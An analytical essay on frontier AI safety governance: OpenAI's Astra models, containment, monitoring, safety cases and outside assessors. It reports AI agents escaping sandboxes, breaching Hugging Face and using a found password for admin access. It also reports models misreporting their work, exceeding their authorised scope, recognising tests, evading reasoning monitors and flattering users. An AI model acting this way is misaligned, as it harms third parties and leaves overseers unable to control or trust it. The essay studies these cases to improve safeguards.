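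### GPT-6 Astra in August and September

Astra, which took no part in the breach, was still in development when OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company immediately tightened the security of the weights and test environments, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements. It also planned outside testing and began preparing security advice for the testers, who could otherwise have become a weak point.

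A Critical rating requires safeguards during development, so a finding about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks immediately changed how OpenAI's researchers could work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the delay may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

The breach and the Astra finding together led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, as it described on 18 August. During the pause, it strengthened and attacked its own research environments and widened its monitoring. Many Astra workloads stayed paused longer, until staff could move them to more secure environments. OpenAI gave priority to moving safety and alignment work, which was sensible because decisions about the rest of the work depended on better evidence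 of alignment.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run while it trained and tested on a smaller scale, and restarted the run on 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The company worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test and discovered two unknown flaws while taking it. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded.

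Confirming the rating took 25 days. If OpenAI had waited for that confirmation before acting, its researchers would have spent most of August training and using a Critical model under the old security arrangements.

For Astra's release, OpenAI considered harm from malicious users and from the model's own unauthorised actions. It trained Astra to refuse malicious users more reliably. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI then set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky and restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It planned to give defenders wider access later.

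Restricting customers' access does little to stop a model from misbehaving unprompted, and nothing to stop it from doing so before release. To address this risk, OpenAI relied on training Astra to stay within its authorised scope and on a monitor, similar to the one it uses internally, that can pause a task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the paused action, but a task running through the API stops.

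OpenAI also turned the Hugging Face incident into a test. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the breach and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of tests that simulated the original setting. Astra never did, and it still solved some tasks honestly. This is a large improvement, but the same incident had also guided OpenAI's alignment work, and OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement how different the training tasks were from the test.

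### Should training or containment come first?

Machine-safety engineers design hazards out before they add guards, and there is a strong case for doing the same with AI. If a model doesn't try to escape, safety doesn't depend on the sandbox holding. That disposition also stays with the model at every later stage, including on computers the developer doesn't control. Monitoring takes computing power for as long as the model runs, and containment has to hold against models that become more capable with each release. Containment can also fail after testing, as OpenAI's tested and validated sandbox did in July.

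The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September guidelines treat better training as the first line of defence, backed by containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it wrote that monitoring "cannot replace good alignment" and that it wanted future models never to trigger the safeguards.

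The opposing case is that a developer can't yet tell whether the design has worked. The developer has to rely on test scores, which can be distorted if the model recognizes that it is being tested, and further training can make even an accurate score out of date. Containment can work without anyone knowing the model's goals, because even a badly aligned model can't reach the internet from a cluster that has no connection to it. Confirming that the cluster is isolated is difficult, as OpenAI discovered, but engineers know how to look for routes out and can hire people or use models to attack those routes.

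Developers can resolve much of this disagreement by deciding separately what to fix and what to rely on until it is fixed. Training is usually the better place to remove the cause of misbehaviour. But a model starts acting before it has finished learning how to behave, so containment has to be ready before the first practice task, even if training has priority in the budget.

Under its approach of 18 November 2026, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when alignment is least certain. As models get wider access in deployment, it relies more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system. ITHome adds that during internal deployment the company looks especially for attempts to get round security restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised places.

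The change in balance between containment and other safeguards is partly unavoidable. A model can practise programming in a sealed environment, but an assistant is much less useful if it can't access its user's email. Each permission that makes the model more useful also removes some containment, so other safeguards have to make up for the loss.

This also means OpenAI relies most on alignment when a failure could affect the most people. Much of the evidence for that alignment comes from research environments, where the model had fewer tools and less to gain by misbehaving. The long-running model passed its tests for internal use and then behaved in ways those tests hadn't covered. Developers can reduce this problem by widening access in small steps and checking the model's behaviour at each step, so that they never have to rely on evidence from a very different setting. They should also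 be willing to go back a step, as OpenAI did when it paused work again in September.

### When one mistake weakens every layer

Developers often describe training, monitoring and isolation as layers of defence, meaning that if one fails, another may still work. A second layer adds less protection if it fails for the same reasons as the first.

Suppose training fails to prevent a harmful action in 10% of dangerous situations, and a monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the failures are independent, a harmful action gets through in 1% of dangerous situations. Now suppose the developer used the same assessment to design the training and the monitor, and the assessment is badly wrong about 5% of these situations. Both layers fail in that 5%, and in the other 95% they fail independently as before. A harmful action then gets through in 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%, of dangerous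 situations.

In general, if errors in the assessment make both layers fail in a share *s* of situations, and the layers otherwise fail at rates *a* and *b*, harm gets through in *s* + (1 − *s*)*ab* of situations. The table keeps the ordinary failure rate at 10% and shows the effect of adding a third layer based on the same assessment.

| Share of situations in which the assessment misleads every layer | Harm gets through two layers | Harm gets through three layers |
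|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.1% |

The third layer cuts the harm by nine-tenths when there is no shared error, but only by about a seventh when there is a 5% shared error. In the second case, a developer would do better to look for the mistake in the assessment than to add another monitor.

The developer can also miss the problem by testing each layer separately. In this example, each layer fails in 14.5% of situations overall, because the 5% in which both fail together counts toward each layer's rate. If each layer's overall rate were instead 10%, including the shared failures, a developer who multiplied the two rates would report that both layers fail in 1% of situations, when the true figure is about 5.3%. To find the true figure, the developer would have to test the layers together on situations the original assessors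 hadn't thought of.

The Hugging Face incident is an example of a shared error, although nobody can quantify it. OpenAI had considered these tests less risky than other work and trusted the sandbox to contain them, so the tests had neither the monitors nor the usual production safeguards in place when the sandbox failed.

Shared errors can also develop gradually. Carlucci and colleagues used another method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to study how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. In their model of a company, one set of policies controls the agent's permissions, the coding standards, the review of its work and the monitor's settings. Staff grant exceptions to finish urgent jobs, remove alerts that never seem to catch a problem and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each change is reasonable, but they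 all come from pressure to get more done and leave less room for error.

A new model can suddenly produce the same problem. If a company calibrated its monitor on the old model and nobody updates the system prompt when the new one arrives, several controls become outdated at once. Reviewers may also help less than expected. An agent usually supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first may check whether the code matches it but forget to ask whether the change is a good idea. Carlucci and colleagues haven't shown that any of this happens at a particular company. FRAM also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, and a scheming model would make these problems worse.

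Some changes in a model can weaken both the evidence from training and the controls. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Recognising tests could make the results of alignment training look better than they are. Evading the monitor would hide the failures that training left behind, and an incomplete report would hide them from the user. The developer shouldn't multiply those failure rates as if they were independent.

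### What independent assessment can add, and what it costs

One remedy is to have a second team assess the same risk by a different method. If the second assessment catches four-fifths of the shared errors and the developer acts on what it finds, the 5% in the example falls to 1%, and the harm that gets through falls from 6% to 2%. If the second team uses the same tests and assumptions, it might catch only a tenth of those errors, and the harm would fall only to about 5.5%.

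Astra's results show how much a second test method can matter. Astra behaved far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's test based on the Hugging Face incident, but worse in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, described earlier. The tests measured somewhat different things, with OpenAI's concentrating on explicit restrictions. The institute found that Astra behaved much better when its instructions ruled out everything they didn't list, so it may have learned to obey stated limits better than implied ones. A developer with only OpenAI's result could easily have given Astra wide permissions and vague instructions, a combination that the institute's result suggests is risky.

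In November OpenAI arranged for outside assessors to work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests after post-training. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers but with some published results. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this.

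thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is a good way to check one risk across several stages. If Apollo finds that training did reward subversion, for example, everyone will have reason to look harder at the reassuring results from the other stages.

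Apollo is committing six specialists for four months to its part alone. OpenAI's researchers will also need time to explain their systems. Assessors need access to unreleased models, source code and training data, and each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak. The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include a secure on-site environment and rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Few companies outside the largest developers could do all this for every model, but a smaller company could at least have a different team write its second set of tests.

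An assessor's independence is also limited when the company controls the evidence. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may explain how these restrictions affected its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

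The scope of an investigation can matter as much as access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The agents had begun leaving messages in May, during training. The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the weeks in which the behaviour developed. METR's new assignment covers a training run, so it could provide outside evidence about training, which the July review left out.

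## Deciding whether to proceed, and assessing again

Some risk remains after a developer retrains a model and adds controls, and the developer has to accept or reject this residual risk when deciding whether to proceed. The risk depends on the proposed use, so the same model can be safe enough for 50 employees working in a sandbox but too dangerous for the public. A developer who rejects one use can still allow a narrower one instead of withholding the model altogether.

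*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes how safety engineers decide whether to proceed. A "risk owner" either accepts the residual risk or spends more to reduce it. In Britain, the principle is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a monitor costs $3 million a year and prevents an expected $2 million of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but ALARP would probably require it, because the cost isn't grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

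ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, since a developer could take every practicable measure and still have a model that nobody should release. Feakins and colleagues also think the principle helps with catastrophes so severe that even a negligible chance of one seems intolerable. I doubt it helps much there, because if the harm is effectively infinite, no safeguard costs too much, and a developer following the principle would never stop adding them.

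### A safety case, claim by claim

A safety case sets out the reasons for accepting a residual risk. Anthropic thinks it is probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, and suggests that a case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a developer can argue that a system lacks a dangerous capability, that safeguards contain it, or that the system won't use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. A single case can combine these arguments.

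In an invented example, a developer wants a coding agent to work unattended on the developer's own code for three months. In an early test, the agent exceeded its instructions in 1 session in 50, so the developer retrained it, then added a monitor and a sandbox. The conclusion of the case is that the agent has at most about a 1% chance of making an unauthorised change to a live system.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
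|---|---|---|
| The agent will run no more than 2,000 sessions | A cap in the software that starts sessions | Another team starts sessions some other way |
| It will try to exceed its instructions in at most 1 session in 1,000 | No attempts in 3,000 sessions of a held-out test | The agent recognised the test |
| The monitor will stop at least 95% of attempts | It stopped all 60 attempts that testers planted | Real attempts are less obvious |
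| The sandbox will contain at least 90% of the attempts the monitor misses | It contained all 30 escapes that testers tried | Attempts that fool the monitor are also better at escaping |

The test results support each of the last three limits with about 95% confidence. At those limits, the agent would make 2 attempts in three months. An average of 0.1 attempts would get past the monitor and 0.01 would also get out of the sandbox, which gives the 1% figure. Without the retraining, there would be 40 attempts and about an 18% chance of at least one unauthorised change, so the conclusion depends on the retraining as well as the controls.

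A reviewer can check the cap on sessions in an afternoon. The claim about the agent's behaviour is much harder to check, and if the true rate is 1 in 100, the final figure rises from 1% to about 10%. The strength of the sandbox claim depends on which escapes the testers tried. If they tried only ordinary ones, the sandbox might contain just half of the attempts subtle enough to fool the monitor, and the final figure would rise from 1% to 5%.

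The calculation also assumes that these are the only routes to the harm, which isn't stated in the table. The agent could stay within its instructions and write a faulty change that a tired engineer approves, and neither the monitor nor the sandbox would stop that. A good reviewer spends at least as much time looking for missing routes as checking the numbers.

### OpenAI's proposal and an objection from safety engineers

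In its guidelines of 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed working towards safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend that developers clean up training data using AI agents and manual review. Developers should also attack the sandbox with checkpoints from the training run, and attack any service the model could access, such as a cache of internet pages. A monitor should be able to page someone and pause the run automatically.

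The guidelines also recommend write-once storage for records of what agents did. This is a small measure, but a safety case depends on reliable evidence, and an agent that can edit its own records can delete evidence of its misbehavior.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity. OpenAI is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment.

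Feakins and colleagues had already criticised AI safety cases in March for starting too late. In their view, most published work starts with a finished model and argues that it is safe to deploy because testers couldn't find a serious problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only one part of the argument for its safety. A safety case for an AI model should likewise begin in development and continue until the developer retires the model. A safety case covering a model's knowledge of dangerous weapons would start with the pre-training data, then record how much risk remained after post-training and after each further safeguard.

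They also object to separate cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's proposal starts during training, which helps meet the first objection, but it covers only reinforcement learning, so it does less to meet the second.

A safety case written late can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that serves only to approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues take the idea from the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly worries that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, and does so throughout development. Their reply is fair on timing, but a team that has to argue for safety will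 still tend to look for evidence that supports its case, so someone else should be assigned to attack the argument.

The comparison with aircraft is only partly convincing. Engineers can predict from physics how a wing will behave, but nobody can predict from a training plan everything a model will do. A safety argument for AI therefore has to rely more on tests, even if developers document every earlier decision well. The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also draws its evidence from published research rather than from one real model, so it shows how to lay out a better case, but not that a developer could complete one.

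### Absolute or marginal risk?

Developers disagree about whether to judge residual risk in absolute or marginal terms. Absolute risk is the harm that a model could contribute to, whatever other companies do. Marginal risk is the harm it could contribute to beyond what people can already do with competitors' models. A model can have a high absolute risk and a low marginal risk.

The best argument for using marginal risk is that it measures what a developer's decision would change. Suppose a model would lead to eight more successful crimes a year, and a rival will release a model equally helpful to criminals in three months. Holding the first model back would prevent only about two crimes, and could even increase harm if customers move to a rival with weaker filters. Dario Amodei estimates that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays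 the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

The main objection to judging a model by the risk it adds is that every company can do the same. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can say that its own adds almost no risk beyond the other's, even though withholding both would prevent all the harm. Small increases also accumulate. Suppose each company accepts a release that adds no more than two crimes a year to the current total. Five releases that add 1.5 each would all pass, and together they would add 7.5. If increases were measured from a fixed baseline, the second release would fail because it would bring the total increase to three.

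People who prefer absolute risk can point out that victims suffer the total harm, not one company's share of it. A regulator can also apply an absolute limit to every company without guessing what rivals will do. But a company acting alone can't control the total, which was part of Anthropic's defence for weakening its commitments.

The marginal argument is much stronger for misuse than for a model's own misbehaviour. If one model refuses to help a criminal, the criminal can try another. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the existence of Anthropic's models did not reduce the damage. Absolute risk is therefore the better standard for training and internal use. For a public release, a developer should report both absolute and marginal risk, and should compare its model with those that people can use today, because forecasts of a rival's next release are too easy to exaggerate.

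### Decisions that followed a finding

In September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the internet through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run. It also paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, as Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes. The wider pause made sense because other runs may have had the same gap. It was the second pause in two months, after a two-week one in August.

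On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user.

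The model had also become better at completing difficult tasks. Digital Trends reports that it was less likely to stop early, but sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. Shelving the release protects customers, but employees who work on the model still need it to be monitored and isolated to the degree its test results warrant.

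Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he said OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, warned against just training the model to do better on the tests it had failed.

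GPT-6.2 Astra, a later release, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, according to its system card. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating GPT-6.2 Astra differently from GPT-6.1 Astra, such as a smaller fault or better controls. But OpenAI has not published a limit on inaccurate reporting, so outsiders cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

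Anthropic has also stopped work because of what happened in tests. Four of its models reached real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access on. One found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. Hindustan Times (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. The drawback is that assessors learn less about a model while a test is suspended.

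### Decisions described as precautions

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes him as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts this with OpenAI's September delay, which followed a breach.

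Mathur reports that Anthropic used the delay to set up restricted computing clusters, improve its training data and environments, and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It was also moving over 100 more employees to safety and security work. So the company had findings to act on, even if none of them prompted the delay. Its share-offering filing describes delaying pre-training by more than a month to protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. This may be the same delay.

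A pause that follows a finding can end once the developer has fixed the fault and tested the repair, but a precautionary pause needs a separate condition for ending. Without one, it will probably end because of commercial pressure. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. That leaves a lot to the company's judgement, but it is better than promising to resume on a fixed date whatever happens.

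Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei recommends a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic might lengthen the period over time.

The wait delays research by less than its full length because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research *g* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *w* days delays progress by *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days. For a model that makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays progress by a little over two days, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 10 to 15. If the new model doubles the speed, the delay from a 14-day wait is a week. A two-week wait therefore does little to limit the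 pace of research, and is more useful for giving assessors time to test the model before its successors depend on its work.

Anthropic presents the wait as an experiment, but announced it less than three weeks after declaring that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. WPXI reports that by then METR had also attributed much of the company's faster progress to help from AI. It would be reasonable to call the wait a modest response to these findings.

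### Who may overrule a finding?

A developer can overrule a finding without anyone clearly deciding to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But it scored well on automated tests, users in a small trial seemed to like it, and none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

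OpenAI said in May 2025 that an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the reward that limited sycophancy. It also changed its release process so that staff would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and concerns about matters such as deception or personality could block a release even if the trial with users went well.

The testers' unease was a finding, but it wasn't quantified, and OpenAI had to weigh it against several metrics that looked good. OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days and written a test for what the testers had noticed. The episode also supports Feakins and colleagues' point about scope. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, and a safety case of that kind could have been sound without covering sycophancy.

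A manager may overrule a finding because they think it is wrong, in which case they should show why, preferably with another test. Or they may accept the finding and think the risk is worth taking. More testing won't settle whether the risk is worth taking, so the company needs a risk owner with the authority to decide and a duty to write down the reasons. Someone whose bonus depends on the launch is a poor choice for the role. It also makes sense to let many people pause a launch but only a few restart it, because a mistaken pause is usually easier to correct than a mistaken release.

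Barez thinks decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI's process lets leaders reject their safety advisers' recommendation. Amodei's proposed legislation would give regulators a veto. Courts can also intervene, though usually afterwards. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that put growth before safety. A court has yet to rule on those allegations.

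### What embedded assessors can see

Critics say the agreements OpenAI signed with its four outside assessors on 16 November fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which of its employees the team may speak to. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October. thezvi adds that the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, a serious omission if the worry is that managers will overrule findings.

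Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed also see the terms as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why assessors had to negotiate for small improvements in access after such a public promise. The three have first-hand knowledge but are in dispute with the company.

The risk of leaks is a legitimate reason for some limits, and OpenAI is still giving the assessors far more than outsiders usually get. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and it and Transluce intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. The second would include information on how test results affect release decisions, which would address one of the larger gaps in what outsiders know.

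Anthropic's agreement with METR is closer to what Altman promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices.

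Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Both companies also choose their own assessors, who may be reluctant to risk losing future access.

Assessors need time as well as access. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. It delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, and Greenblatt, who took part, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Apollo's four months should let people check much more of the evidence themselves.

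### When an assessment expires

The invented safety case for the coding agent covers one version of the agent, one set of permissions and three months of use. If any of these changes, the developer has to reopen the decision but doesn't always have to repeat every test.

| What changes | What to check again | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | How often the agent exceeds its instructions, and how well the monitor detects it | Training can bring back old faults or make them harder to notice |
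| A new tool, such as email | The sandbox and the agent's behaviour with the tool | The tool may provide a way out |
| Wider access, from 2,000 sessions to 20,000 | The final calculation | The chance of harm rises from 1% to about 10% with the same agent |
| An incident or near miss | Any claim that it contradicts | A test result may not hold in real use |
| The end of the three months | Every claim, at least briefly | Tasks and methods of attack may have changed without anyone noticing |

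Near misses deserve more attention than they usually get, because they can show that an agent misbehaves more often than estimated, even when the controls work. Suppose a developer estimates that its agent will try to exceed its instructions in 1 in 1,000 sessions, but the monitor stops three attempts in the first 500. If the estimate were right, the chance of seeing three or more attempts that soon would be only about 1.4%. The estimate is probably too low, and the developer should stop the unattended sessions until it has a new one.

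Gradual changes are easier to miss than sudden ones. If each of ten updates makes the agent 10% more likely to exceed its instructions, no single update looks alarming, but the rate ends up 2.6 times as high. A developer should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one it assessed fully.

Rules about which models an assessment covers can also leave gaps. The process in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, but it applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks from getting around oversight. A developer may need a separate rule that requires another assessment when it gives an internal agent new permissions.

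A company that updates its agent every week can't run a two-week assessment each time. If it tries, staff will start treating the assessment as a formality. A short test after each update is more realistic, provided everyone understands its limits. A test of 300 sessions is too small to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,000, but if an update had brought back the original rate of 1 in 50, the test would miss it less than 1% of the time.
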